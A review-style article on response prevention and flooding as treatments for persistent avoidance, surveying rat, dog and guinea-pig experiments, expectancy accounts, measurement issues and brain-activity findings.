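# Response prevention and flooding as treatments for persistent avoidance

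## Why avoidance persists and what response prevention is meant to do

An animal or a person who has learned to avoid a danger may go on avoiding it long after the danger has gone. Response prevention and flooding are treatments for this persistent avoidance. In response prevention, an experimenter or therapist blocks the avoidance and presents the feared situation without the harm that used to follow. Flooding adds long exposure at full strength. Psychologists have studied both in laboratory animals since the 1960s. Clinicians use a related treatment, exposure and response prevention (ERP), for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people carry out rituals such as repeated hand-washing to ward off some feared harm. Artificial agents that learn from rewards and penalties can also keep avoiding an action long after their designers have removed the penalty for it.

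### A rat on a platform

Bravo-Rivera, Roman-Ortiz and colleagues (2015), in *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum*, trained hungry rats to press a bar for sucrose pellets. About every three minutes, a tone sounded for 30 seconds, and a mild current ran through the metal floor during the last two seconds. A low acrylic platform, 14 centimetres square, stood in the corner opposite the bar and protected the rat from the shock. A rat on the platform could not reach the bar, so avoiding the shock meant giving up food. Over ten days, with nine tones a day, the rats learned to step onto the platform when they heard the tone.

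The researchers then switched off the shock and changed nothing else. They played 15 tones a day for two days, and two more on the third day as a test. Average time on the platform fell from 66% of the tone to 10% during the first day without shock, and was 24% at the test. But 7 of the 23 rats still spent more than 40% of the tone on the platform at the test, giving up food to avoid a shock that no longer came. Freezing, a common measure of fear in rats, did not reliably predict time on the platform, so these 7 were not clearly the most frightened. With only 23 animals, though, the study could easily have missed a modest link.

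The tone in this experiment is a warning signal (the conditioned stimulus, or CS), a cue the animal has learned to connect with harm. The shock is the aversive event (the unconditioned stimulus, or US). Stepping onto the platform is an avoidance response because it prevents a shock that has not yet begun. Leaving the grid once the current is running would be an escape response.

*Measuring maladaptive avoidance* (Ball and Gunaydin, 2022) defines active avoidance as performing a learned action to prevent harm, and passive avoidance as withholding one for the same reason. The rat on the platform is avoiding actively. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard experiment on passive avoidance, which uses a brightly lit compartment and a dark one. Rats prefer the dark, but a rat that gets a shock on entering the dark compartment will often stay in the light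 from then on. The difference matters for treatment because an experimenter can block active avoidance by keeping the rat off the platform, but has to block passive avoidance by getting the rat to enter the dark compartment, which it has learned not to do.

Extinction means both a procedure, repeatedly presenting the signal without the aversive event, and its result, the fading of what the animal had learned. The animal's fear of the tone and its habit of stepping up can both fade, but not necessarily together.

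### Two-factor theory and the puzzle of persistence

Early in the twentieth century, psychologists thought avoidance was a simple reflex. A dog that had felt a shock after a signal would flex its leg at the signal, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a metronome. But salivating made no difference to whether Pavlov's dogs got food, whereas flexing the leg cancelled the shock. This suggests that the dog flexes its leg because flexing prevents the shock. The behaviourists who then dominated psychology, however, would not explain an action by a shock that had not occurred.

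The American psychologist O. H. Mowrer offered a way out in 1947, and his two-factor theory has two steps:

1. The tone and the shock occur together until the tone alone frightens the animal. This is Pavlovian learning.
2. The frightened animal does something that ends the tone or takes it further away. Its fear drops, and the drop in fear reinforces whatever it has just done. This is instrumental learning, in which consequences shape behaviour.

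In Mowrer's theory, the animal responds to escape the tone. Krypotos and colleagues point out that he regarded the absence of the shock as only a by-product. The theory also gave therapists the rule that patients should stay in the feared situation until their fear subsides, because leaving at the height of fear would reward leaving. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026), the theory's basic ideas still guide research on avoidance.

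Avoidance often lasts after the shock is disconnected, as it did in the seven rats and in the dogs of Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne, which went on jumping a barrier long after the shock was off. This is a problem for Mowrer's account. Each time a well-trained rat steps up, it hears the tone and feels no shock, so by Mowrer's first step its fear of the tone should weaken. *Overcoming Avoidance in Anxiety Disorders* (Dymond, 2019) quotes the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and colleagues, who write that "every trial is an extinction trial once avoidance is fully acquired." As the fear weakens, stepping up brings less relief and is reinforced less. While the shock is still connected, a rat that fails to step up is shocked again and its fear recovers. Once the experimenter disconnects the shock, nothing restores the fear, and the avoidance should soon fade.

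Avoidance usually fades eventually. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (2018) describes a model in which jumping a barrier to avoid a shock carries a small penalty. After the shock is turned off, the simulated animal keeps jumping for a while and then stops. The question is therefore why avoidance fades so slowly, and why it fades much more slowly in some individuals than in others.

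### What an avoider cannot find out

In 1973 the psychologists Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed that avoidance persists because of what the animal expects. In their account, a trained animal expects no shock if it responds and a shock if it does not. It prefers no shock, so it responds. After the experimenter disconnects the shock, every response confirms the first expectation, but the animal never tests the second. It therefore cannot tell whether the shock has gone or stepping onto the platform prevented it.

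Suppose a rat is 90% sure that the shock is still connected, which is odds of nine to one, and that a connected shock would follow 80% of the tones at which the rat stays on the grid. If the rat steps onto the platform at every tone, it feels nothing whether or not the shock is connected, so the odds stay at nine to one however many tones it hears. If it stays on the grid and feels nothing, the odds fall to a fifth of what they were, because a tone without a shock is five times as likely when the shock is disconnected. One such tone takes the rat from 90% to about 64%, and three take it below 7%. In general, *n* tones without a shock on the grid multiply the odds by (1 − *r*)^*n*, where *r* is the share of tones that a connected shock would follow.

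The argument holds even if rats do nothing like this arithmetic. In many theories of learning since the 1970s, starting with Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's model, animals learn only when something surprises them. A rat on the platform expects no shock and gets none, so under these theories its expectations don't change.

The argument assumes that the response is a perfect safeguard. If shocks occasionally reached the platform, a long period there without one would be some evidence that the shocks had stopped. The argument also assumes that the animal always responds, but rats don't. Bravo-Rivera and colleagues counted a rat as avoiding even when it had only two paws on the platform, because rats typically test the floor bars with their front paws during the tone. The food they miss while on the platform gives them another reason to step down. A rat that occasionally tests the bars can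 discover that they are safe, which may be why most of the rats stopped avoiding.

People can also face a feared situation without learning that it is safe. Krypotos and colleagues give the example of passengers who fear a panic attack in the air and will board a plane only with anti-anxiety pills in their pocket. When nothing terrible happens, they can credit the pills. Similarly, *A dimensional measure of safety behavior* (2021) raises the possibility that people who avoid to some degree during extinction attribute the missing shock partly to their own precautions. People who stay away altogether have no chance to be surprised by the threat's absence, as *Threat expectancies in a VR fear conditioning paradigm follow non-linear extinction patterns* (2025) notes. Avoidance can prevent this learning even without intense fear. *The road not taken* (2026) treats it as a case of selective sampling,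 in which people keep a mistaken bad impression of an option because they no longer try it.

Some precautions may be helpful, because allowing them can bring patients into treatment who would otherwise refuse it. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024) cites reports that patients are more willing to undergo exposure treatment when they may keep some safety behaviours.

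Avoidance may also persist for reasons other than missing information. Ball and Gunaydin agree that animals free to avoid get fewer chances to unlearn the connection between signal and harm, but they add that long-practised avoidance can become a habit, which the signal triggers whatever the outcome. Someone may start checking a lock as a precaution against burglary and end up doing it simply because they are leaving home. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* (2025) speculates that in some patients the relief of escaping harm never wears off. These patients would continue to be surprised when the harm didn't come, so each avoidance would be rewarding again. The explanation matters for treatment, because showing that the signal is harmless should be enough for someone who only lacks information, but a habit might persist anyway.

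### Four extinction procedures

Researchers have tried to end avoidance with several procedures but have not always given them distinct names. Dymond found that studies with human volunteers used "extinction" for withholding the shock whether or not participants could still make the avoidance response. The procedures give the learner quite different things to observe.

| Procedure | Aversive event | Avoidance response | What the learner can observe |
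|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extinction | Off | Free | No harm after responding; no harm without responding only if the learner happens not to respond |
| Response prevention | Off | Blocked | No harm after the signal, without any response |
| Flooding | Off | Blocked throughout a long exposure at full strength | No harm however long the situation lasts, and fear that may subside without escape |
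| Operant extinction | On, whatever the learner does | Free | Harm in spite of the response |

The seven persistent rats went through ordinary extinction, which remains a standard procedure. For example, in *Mild concussion impairs extinction of avoidance and alters respective brain circuits*, Martínez-Guzmán, Cáceres-Chacón and colleagues (2026) played their rats 14 tones a day without shock for three days, with the platform in place. In this procedure, an animal's own behaviour determines how much it learns, so the animals that avoid most reliably get the least evidence that the shocks have stopped.

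Dymond lists three procedures under operant extinction. One of them, removing the shock altogether, closely resembles ordinary extinction. The distinctive version keeps the shock and makes it unavoidable, whereas in punishment the shock comes only if the animal responds. The rat learns that stepping up is useless, so it has a reason to stop, but a shock still follows the tone, so it has no reason to fear the tone less. Dymond therefore expects the avoidance to stop while the fear remains, and warns of emotional side effects. The same thing sometimes happens in daily life, as when people have panic attacks despite taking every precaution against them.

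Flooding overlaps with response prevention, and animal researchers often use the two terms as synonyms. When they differ, it is in how long the exposure continues without a break. A rat behind a barrier may hear a series of short tones with pauses between them, while flooding keeps the animal or patient in the feared situation for a long unbroken stretch. In implosion, or implosive therapy, which the American psychologist Thomas Stampfl developed around 1960, the therapist describes feared scenes in exaggerated form and the patient imagines them. A patient who imagines a spider learns mainly that the fear itself is bearable and passes, rather than learning something about spiders, as they would by holding a real one.

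Response prevention is meant to let learners observe what avoidance has kept them from observing, that no harm follows the signal even when they don't respond. Martínez-Rivera, Sánchez-Navarro and colleagues (2020), in *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, used the same platform task but blocked access to the platform with a Plexiglas barrier. They then played 15 tones a day without shock, for four or ten days, as a laboratory counterpart of ERP. In human studies, experimenters tell participants that they can no longer avoid, remove the on-screen cue that shows when avoiding is possible, or disable the response key.

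In a later version of the expectancy account, the psychologist Peter Lovibond holds that expecting harm produces fear. A rat that hears the tone and cannot reach its platform should therefore become more afraid before it becomes less afraid. It may also keep trying to avoid the harm, just as a human volunteer may keep pressing a disabled key, so Dymond urges researchers to keep recording responses while they block them.

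A rat kept on the grid by a barrier can observe that the tone passes without harm, but not that this is also true when it is free to step up. It may learn that the tone is now safe, or only that the tone is safe while the barrier is there. To find out which, the experimenter has to remove the barrier, sound the tone and see whether the rat steps up.

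## Animal experiments on whether blocking speeds extinction

Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne ran this test on dogs in "Traumatic avoidance learning: the outcomes of several extinction procedures with dogs" (1953). They used a shuttle box, which has two compartments with a hurdle between them. After a warning signal, a dog could avoid an intense shock through the floor by jumping the hurdle. Once the dogs were jumping reliably, the experimenters tried to stop them with ordinary extinction, a glass barrier that blocked the jump, a shock for jumping, and the barrier and the shock together.

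Seven dogs were evidently still jumping after 200 trials of ordinary extinction, since the experimenters then began to punish them for it. In the punishment trials, a dog got a three-second shock only if it jumped at the signal. Church (1963), in *Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, reports that 3 of 13 dogs stopped jumping within 100 of these trials. One was from the group of seven, and the other two were among six dogs that had gone through only 10 trials of ordinary extinction.

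The result for the glass barrier is less clear. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, write that blocking ended avoidance "only in 7 out of 9 dogs" once the barrier was removed. The word "only" is odd, because seven out of nine would be a good result, far better than the one for punishment. Possibly seven dogs kept jumping and two stopped, in which case the barrier did about as badly as punishment. Because the count is in doubt, these dogs are weak evidence for or against blocking. The dogs that got both treatments can't show the effect of the barrier alone.

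Church also describes Brush's larger 1957 study of punishment. Among dogs first given 10 trials of ordinary extinction, 73% stopped jumping within 100 punished trials, compared with 36% of dogs first given 200. A dog that jumped on every trial would have made 190 more successful jumps during the longer extinction, and these seem to have made the habit harder to break.

### Punishing the avoidance response

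The dogs that kept jumping apparently expected the shock. They vocalised beforehand, and Solomon and his co-authors wrote that they "jumped faster and more vigorously into the shock" than during ordinary extinction. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, describes this as a general pattern. If an experimenter punishes an avoidance response with the same kind of shock that established it, the response at first gets stronger. It may weaken after several punishments, but it doesn't always.

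An experiment by J. M. Carlsmith suggests why. Half of his rats learned to run down an alley to avoid a shock, and the other half to avoid a loud horn. Carlsmith then punished them for running, some with the shock and some with the horn. Rats took much longer to stop running when they were punished with the same thing they had learned to avoid. The familiar punishment may recreate the conditions in which running had kept them from harm.

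Punishment had mixed effects in other experiments with rats. Whiteis punished six rats for running, and four of them kept running for all 250 trials, at about four feet per second. Four of six unpunished rats stopped. But Kamin later found that punished rats in a shuttle box stopped responding sooner than unpunished ones, even when the shock came 40 seconds after the response. Church concluded that punishment can speed extinction, slow it or have no effect, and that nobody had yet produced all three results by varying one condition.

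Even when punishment works, the animal still receives a shock in the place it fears, so unlike a blocked animal, it can't learn that the danger has gone.

### Blocking in rats and guinea pigs

Blocking has worked much better with smaller animals. In the same year as the dog experiment, Page and Hall trained two groups of rats to leave the white compartment of a box for one with clear glass sides, then turned off the shock. One group could leave as before, but a closed door kept the other group in the white compartment for the first five trials. Riddle (1976) reports in *Extinction of the avoidance response and fear reduction through second-order conditioning* that the blocked rats needed significantly fewer trials to reach the experimenters' criterion for extinction. Page got the same result in 1955, and also found signs that the blocked rats were still afraid of the white compartment.

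Riddle's own experiment followed a similar plan with more blocking. A light came on in a white compartment, the door to a black compartment opened at the same moment, and a shock followed three seconds later unless the rat had left. Of 36 rats, 12 went through ordinary extinction and 12 spent 20 trials behind a closed door before ordinary extinction began. Again the blocked rats stopped avoiding sooner. (The remaining 12 tested a different treatment.)

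In boxes like these, the shock always comes on the same side, so the compartment itself can become a warning signal. Riddle cites 1962 experiments by McAllister and McAllister, in which rats learned to fear the apparatus as well as the signal. An experimenter can therefore confront a rat with what it fears by keeping it in the dangerous compartment. The Canadian psychologist Morrie Baum used this approach in 1966. Instead of separate blocked trials, he kept rats in the apparatus for one continuous period with avoidance blocked, and afterwards they quickly stopped avoiding.

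Baum and Higgins (1971), in *Extinction of an avoidance response using response prevention (flooding)*, repeated the experiment with 36 female guinea pigs. After avoidance training, some animals went straight into ordinary extinction. Others first spent 15 minutes either confined to the feared compartment or in a neutral place. The animals confined to the feared compartment stopped avoiding soonest. Without the neutral group, this benefit could have been attributed to the 15-minute break between the last shock and the first extinction trial.

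The neutral group doesn't show whether blocking has any effect beyond that of the exposure it provides. An animal that is free to leave usually does so quickly, so it spends little time in the feared place on each trial. A guinea pig that left after two seconds would need 450 trials to spend as long in the feared compartment as a blocked animal spends there in 15 minutes. Blocking might therefore be only a very efficient way to provide exposure. It would still be useful, but counting trials would exaggerate the difference between the two treatments.

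### How much blocking an animal needs

Baum then varied the length of blocking and the severity of the original shock. The longer he blocked rats, the sooner they stopped avoiding once the blocking ended. Rats that had learned to avoid a more severe shock needed longer blocking before they stopped.

Longer blocking gives a rat more evidence that the shock has gone, so the effect of length is easy to explain. The effect of severity is more surprising, because the earlier calculation of how a rat might update its beliefs did not depend on how much the shock hurt. But a rat may want to be surer that the shock has gone before it risks a more painful one. Suppose it will stay on the grid once it is less than 10% sure that a mild shock is still connected, but must be less than 1% sure if the shock is severe. If it starts out 90% sure, and each uneventful tone cuts the odds to a fifth as before,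 it will need three tones for the mild shock and five for the severe one. Severe shock may also produce stronger fear that takes longer to fade, and Baum's results are compatible with both explanations.

The amount of avoidance training also matters. Martínez-Rivera and colleagues compared rats that had practised stepping onto the platform for 8 days with rats that had practised for 20. Both groups then had four days of blocking. They froze equally at first, but the rats with 20 days of training froze significantly more at the end, and their avoidance persisted. These rats also pressed the bar for food less often between tones, which suggests that losing access to the platform had made them anxious in general, not just during the tone.

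The same amount of blocking can therefore succeed in one experiment and fail in another. Negative results call for caution, because blocking that fails after severe shock or long practice may have been too brief.

### Noise, drugs, company and food

Baum and others also tested whether changing the conditions during blocking made it more effective. Baum found that, for rats trained with intense shock, blocking worked better when other rats were present. *Exposure techniques in the reduction of fear*, a review of research on animals and humans, lists further experiments on rats in which rewarding brain stimulation made flooding more efficient and loud noise also helped. Suxomethonium, a drug that relaxes the muscles without acting on the brain, did not help.

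The tranquilliser diazepam made blocking less effective in rats, though still better than no blocking. The rats had 300 avoidance trials over three days. Most then had blocking, spending five minutes a day for four days on the once-dangerous grid after receiving either diazepam or a placebo. Rats that had blocking with the placebo avoided least afterwards. Those on a low dose of diazepam avoided more, those on a high dose more still, and rats that had a placebo and no blocking avoided most. Diazepam may have interfered with learning, or what the rats learned under the drug may not have carried over to when they were off it.

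These results count against the idea that blocking works by giving an animal time to calm down, because a tranquilliser should then have made blocking more effective and a loud noise should have made it less effective. But rewarding brain stimulation and the company of other rats could plausibly be calming, so the experiments don't rule the idea out.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to feed an animal in the feared place so that it connects the place with something good. Riddle describes a 1973 experiment by Delprato in which rats faced the feared situation in gradual steps. Rats that ate during these steps did about as well as untreated rats. Rats that took the same steps without food did significantly better, and so did rats that went through ordinary extinction.

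Dickson (1971), in *An Analysis of Wolfe's Reciprocal Inhibition Principle*, discusses the possibility that food sometimes helps because it gets the animal to explore the place it fears. In a 1954 experiment by Lane, rats confined without food crouched by the escape door, while rats with food roamed around and returned to a dish in the middle, so they saw more of the place they feared. Nelson controlled for this difference in the 1960s and found that feeding had no effect on avoidance unless it increased the animal's exposure to what it feared.

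### Blocking that added little

The experiments described so far were on active avoidance, but Dickson studied passive avoidance. Thirsty rats first drank in a small safe compartment at one end of a runway. When they walked out into the longer part of the runway, a door closed behind them and they got an inescapable 15-second shock. Almost all of them then stayed in the safe compartment throughout a five-minute test with the door open.

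Over the next three days, Dickson confined one group in the shock area without shock, for 10 minutes on the first day and 7 minutes on each of the next two. Other groups spent the same sessions shut in the safe compartment, in their home cages or in an empty covered trash can. After each session, Dickson put every rat in the safe compartment with the door open for 20 minutes and recorded how soon it came out and how long it stayed out.

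The rats that had been confined in the shock area came out sooner than those from the safe compartment or the trash can, but no sooner than those that had waited in their home cages. Whether forced exposure appeared to work therefore depended on the comparison group.

The daily tests may explain part of this. Each test was 20 minutes of ordinary extinction, with the door open and no shock, and rats in general ventured out more as the days went on. A rat that was willing to explore could learn during the test what the confined rats had learned beforehand. The trash can may have upset the rats in that group and made them less willing to explore. With eight rats in each group, Dickson could also have missed a moderate advantage of confinement over the home cage. Still, the experiment suggests that how successful blocking looks depends heavily on what the other groups do in the meantime.

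Benline and Simmel found in 1967 that the advantage of blocking could also be short-lived. They gave their animals 20 trials a day for five days. Blocked animals did better at first, but the difference shrank each day, and on the fifth day all groups performed about equally. Riddle takes this to mean that blocking suppressed avoidance only temporarily.

The gap could also have closed because the unblocked animals caught up. A hundred trials without shock is a lot of ordinary extinction training, and animals that sometimes fail to respond will learn from it. If the blocked animals went back to avoiding, the effect of blocking did not last. If their avoidance stayed the same while the others came to avoid less, blocking had sped up extinction, but the unblocked animals had caught up by the fifth day. A shrinking difference between the groups is compatible with both explanations.

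### Counting trials until the animal stops

Most of the early experiments scored an animal by the number of trials it took to stop avoiding. The experimenter lifted the barrier, then repeatedly presented the warning signal without shock until the animal met a criterion, which differed between laboratories. Whiteis counted a rat as having stopped the first time it waited more than 120 seconds. In a related experiment on rats that ran to escape a shock, Seward and Raskin required a wait of only 10 seconds.

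The method is simple and gives a single number for each animal, but it works badly for animals that never stop avoiding, because their score depends on when the experimenter ends testing. This may be why accounts of Solomon's dogs give the number of dogs that stopped instead of an average. Vervliet and Indekeu point out a more serious problem, which is that the early studies of blocking reported trials to criterion but not how often the animals avoided when the barrier was first removed. Since extinction was never immediate, the animals presumably resumed avoiding before they stopped.

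A simple model shows how much the score leaves out. Suppose a group of animals avoids with probability *p* on the first trial after blocking, and that this probability falls by a constant factor *k* on each later trial. The expected number of avoidance responses before the group has stopped altogether is

*p* + *pk* + *pk*² + … = *p* / (1 − *k*).

For an unblocked group with *p* = 1 and *k* = 0.95, the total is 20 responses. If a blocked group averages only 10, it could have *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.95, so that half the animals stay put as soon as the barrier is gone. It could also have *p* = 1 and *k* = 0.9, so that every animal goes straight back to avoiding but gives up faster than unblocked animals do. The total is the same, but in the first case blocking has taught the animals not to avoid, while in the second it has only made them learn this faster afterwards.

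The difference would matter to anyone using blocking as a treatment. A patient who resumes avoiding at the first opportunity may not go through the long series of harmless encounters that an experimenter arranges for a rat. The early experiments mostly can't show which of the two happened. More recent work has counted avoidance at the first test, and Bravo-Rivera and colleagues found that avoidance came back when they returned the platform to rats that had heard many tones without it.

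How quickly ordinary extinction appears to work also depends on when avoidance is measured. In two of the experiments in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, the platform stayed available, and avoidance fell significantly after a single session without shock. An exploratory comparison used only the first tone of the last session. By this measure, avoidance was still clearly lower than at the end of training in one experiment, but the drop was no longer significant in the other, which had 11 rats. Animals often seem to learn within a session and then lose some of the gain by the start of the next, which an experimenter who counts trials within one long session will miss.

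### How far the finding holds

Blocking speeds up the extinction of active avoidance in rats and guinea pigs. Several laboratories found this effect, and it held across different types of apparatus and lengths of blocking. Summarizing the older work on rats, Vervliet and Indekeu write that blocked animals stopped avoiding sooner than animals given ordinary extinction or no treatment. Dickson's experiment gives much less support for an effect on passive avoidance.

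The results with dogs do not show that blocking works in small animals and fails in large ones, because the experiments also differed in shock intensity and apparatus. Solomon's dogs had learned with intense shock, while the later experiments mostly used weaker shocks. Baum found that severity matters within a single species, so a stronger shock could account for at least part of any difference between dogs and rats. The dogs also had to jump back and forth between two compartments, neither permanently safe, whereas the rats and guinea pigs always fled from the same place to the same refuge. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give dogs a mild shock or block them for much longer.

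In these experiments, "quickly" means in fewer trials than an unblocked animal needs, and often many fewer. The evidence from first tests suggests that many animals start avoiding again once the barrier is removed.

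## Animal tests of the fear and avoidance that remain after blocking

A rat that has stopped running from a compartment may still be afraid of it and crouch in a corner instead. Counting the trials until the rat stops avoiding cannot show whether it is still afraid, so from the 1950s some experimenters also tested for residual fear, meaning fear they could still measure after the avoidance had stopped.

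### How experimenters measure residual fear

In the oldest test, the experimenter puts the rat on the safe side, opens the door and records how long the rat takes to enter the compartment where it used to get shocks. A slow return counts as a sign of fear.

Another test relies on the fact that a hungry rat will press a lever steadily for food but presses less when it is frightened. If a rat presses *B* times a minute before the tone and *T* times a minute during it, Bravo-Rivera and colleagues score its fear as

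suppression = 100% × (*B* − *T*) / (*B* + *T*).

The score is 0% if the tone makes no difference and 100% if the rat stops pressing. A rat that drops from 12 presses a minute to 4 scores 50%. Low scores can be misleading, because a rat that scores 25% is pressing at only 60% of its usual rate.

The third measure is freezing, in which the rat stops all movement except breathing. Software usually scores it from video.

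None of these measures reflects fear alone. A slow return is a form of passive avoidance. Lever pressing is hard to interpret when a platform is available, because a rat on the platform can't reach the lever. Freezing and suppression also don't always occur together. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* cites research in which damage to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region, abolished freezing but not suppression.

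Freezing causes a further problem in a shuttle box, where a rat has to move to avoid the shock. A rat too frightened to move will be scored as having stopped avoiding. This is less of a problem on the platform task, because a rat can step onto the platform and then freeze.

### Rats that stopped running but stayed afraid

Page used the return test in 1955, requiring blocked and unblocked rats to go back into the compartment where they had been shocked. Riddle reports that the blocked rats had stopped avoiding sooner but took significantly longer to go back in. Coulter, Riccio and Page found the same combination in 1969 and subtitled their paper "Facilitated extinction but persistence of 'fear'".

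One interpretation is that the compartment still frightened the rats, but blocking had taught them to cope by crouching, freezing or grooming instead of running.

But the blocked rats may also have had too little exposure for their fear to fade. Riddle cites a 1972 experiment by Schiff, Smith and Prochaska in which avoidance fell most steeply within the first minute of total blocking time. If fear fades more slowly than avoidance, an experimenter who tests for fear as soon as the avoidance stops will test blocked rats when their fear has only begun to fade. Unblocked rats take more trials to stop, which may give their fear more time to fade.

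The return test may also have put blocked rats at a disadvantage. A rat kept in the dangerous compartment by a closed door learns what happens when it stays there, but it gets no practice at walking in. It may have been slow to return because it had not applied what it learned about staying to entering.

Riddle's experiment did not clearly reproduce Page's result. The day after training began, Riddle put each hungry rat in the black compartment, with food pellets against the far wall of the white one, and gave it ten chances to go in. Blocked rats took 129 seconds on average and rats given ordinary extinction took 117, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Riddle still describes the blocked rats as more fearful. The eight blocked rats that met the extinction criterion had all shown behaviour such as freezing and grooming, and they were slow to return. But only five of the twelve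 unblocked rats had met the criterion before the trials ended, so Riddle, unlike Page, was not comparing two groups that had both stopped avoiding.

### What the rats did while they were blocked

Spring, Prochaska and Smith (1974), in *Fear reduction in rats through avoidance blocking*, found that blocking could reduce fear, depending on what the rat did while blocked. They blocked rats in an alley for 25 minutes and separated those that explored, moving around and sniffing, from those that were agitated, froze, groomed or sniffed without moving about. They then exposed the rats to the warning signal again and measured their fear. The explorers were less afraid than a control group, but the other blocked rats were more afraid.

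A group containing both kinds of rat could therefore be about as fearful as an unblocked group, as Riddle's was. The mix might also differ between laboratories, which could help explain why only some experimenters found more fear after blocking.

Exploring may have reduced the fear, as it may have done for Lane's roaming rats, but Spring and colleagues did not decide which rats would explore. Rats that were less afraid to begin with, or whose fear faded sooner, would probably have explored more, so exploration could have been a result of lower fear rather than its cause.

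Riddle's third group provides weak evidence that exploration helps. These rats could leave freely, but they heard a new tone along with the familiar light on their first ten extinction trials, and the tone alone on the next ten. They explored more than the other groups and took only 49 seconds on average to return to the white compartment. Even this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and it could have come from the tone rather than the exploration.

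The American psychologist Susan Mineka reviewed the experiments on fear, avoidance and flooding in *The Role of Fear in Theories of Avoidance Learning, Flooding, and Extinction* (1979). She concluded that fear and avoidance often occur separately, so an experimenter can't assume that an animal is no longer afraid because it has stopped avoiding. The early experiments support this conclusion, since rats in them stopped avoiding while they were still afraid. In more recent experiments, rats have avoided while showing little sign of fear.

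### Little fear and just as much avoidance

Bravo-Rivera and colleagues wanted to know why 7 of their 23 rats kept stepping onto the platform after ordinary extinction. These rats might still have associated the tone with the shock, or they might have unlearned the association and kept using the platform anyway.

To find out, the researchers trained a second set of rats in the same way, but removed the platform when they switched off the shock. Each rat then heard 15 tones a day until its suppression was below 25% on the first two tones of a session. This took three to five days, or 45 to 75 tones, compared with 30 tones for the first set. The researchers excluded two of the 24 rats because they never reached this target. Average suppression fell from 80% to 24%. A rat with 80% suppression presses the lever at about a ninth of its usual rate during the tone, and a rat with 24% suppression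 presses at about three fifths of its usual rate.

The next day, the researchers put the platform back and played two tones. Of the rats that had gone without the platform, 27% spent more than 40% of the tone on it, compared with 30% of the rats that had kept it throughout. Average time on the platform was also nearly identical, at 23.6% and 24.2%. But the rats that had gone without it froze for only 6.9% of the tone, compared with 26.0% in the first set.

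Taking the platform away therefore reduced fear without reducing avoidance. If fear of the tone had been the main cause of avoidance, the second set should have avoided much less, especially after hearing up to two and a half times as many harmless tones.

These results are hard to explain if avoidance is just an expression of fear, but there are some reasons for caution. The second set of rats still had some fear, since they pressed the lever noticeably less during the tone. The first set froze for 11.9% of the tone before extinction and for more of it at the test, so part of the gap comes from a rise in their freezing. Perhaps rats that leave the platform freeze because they are now standing on the grid. With 22 and 23 rats, the rates of persistence could also be similar by chance despite a moderate underlying difference.

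### Brain activity that tracked avoidance but not fear

An hour after the test, Bravo-Rivera and colleagues examined the brains of 16 rats from the first set and 12 from the second, chosen to cover a wide range of avoidance. They counted cells containing c-Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. The table gives the correlation between the density of these cells and the time each rat spent on the platform.

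| Brain region | Role suggested by earlier research | Platform present during extinction | Platform absent during extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic cortex | Expressing avoidance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Ventral striatum | Expressing avoidance | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Estimating value | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Basal amygdala | Expressing fear | 0.67 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Infralimbic cortex | Extinguishing fear | −0.74 | 0.41 (not significant) |

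Activity in the first three regions rose with avoidance in both sets of rats. Activity in the amygdala and infralimbic cortex, the two regions most closely connected with fear and its extinction, correlated with avoidance only in rats that had kept the platform. In the second set, 9 of the 12 rats had low amygdala activity and high infralimbic activity, the usual pattern after successful fear extinction, but some of these 9 avoided a lot and others hardly at all.

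Correlations like these can't show that the activity caused the avoidance. Standing on a platform might itself produce some of the activity, and choosing rats with a wide range of avoidance tends to make correlations larger. Experiments that temporarily switch off a region are more informative. *Extinction of Conditioned Fear and Avoidance*, by Rodriguez-Romaguera and Quirk, describes such experiments in rats trained on the platform task. Switching off the basal amygdala reduced both avoidance and freezing. Switching off the prelimbic cortex reduced avoidance but left freezing unchanged, and switching off the ventral striatum reduced avoidance but increased freezing. So the brain can produce fear without avoidance, at least in animals that have not yet been through extinction.

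Rodriguez-Romaguera and Quirk also describe a version of the task with a transparent barrier in front of the platform. After three sessions of blocking, 25% of the rats still avoided, and these rats had frozen more than the others throughout. This seems to contradict the finding that fear and avoidance are separate, but these rats had a fixed number of sessions, whereas Bravo-Rivera and colleagues gave fearful rats extra days until their fear had fallen. Fear that remains high may well keep some rats avoiding, even though others avoid without fear.

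Electrical stimulation of the ventral striatum during an additional blocking session helped rats whose avoidance had persisted after earlier blocking. The lateral orbitofrontal cortex is not yet a clear target for treatment, because accounts of its role differ. Rodriguez-Romaguera and Quirk write that switching it off eliminated persistent avoidance without reducing freezing. Martínez-Rivera and colleagues, who include Quirk, cite the same 2016 paper as evidence that switching off the region where it borders the insular cortex caused persistent avoidance. The two accounts may refer to neighbouring areas with opposite effects.

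Martínez-Guzmán and colleagues also found altered activity in the ventral striatum when they studied ordinary extinction in rats with a mild concussion. The concussed rats spent more time on the platform than uninjured rats during the pauses after the tones, but not during the tones. They had more active cells in the ventral striatum and a normal number in the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the prelimbic area. Evidently, different brain changes can accompany persistent avoidance.

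### Longer avoidance training before blocking

Martínez-Rivera and colleagues' comparison of 8 and 20 days of avoidance training gives a further reason to separate fear from avoidance. By the end of training, the 38 rats with 8 days and the 40 rats with 20 both averaged about 89% of the tone on the platform. After the four days of blocking, the researchers removed the barrier and played one tone. They called a rat persistent if it spent at least 70% of this tone on the platform. In the 8-day group, 37% of the rats were persistent, compared with 75% in the 20-day group. Yet the two groups froze for similar shares of the tone, 26% and 25%.

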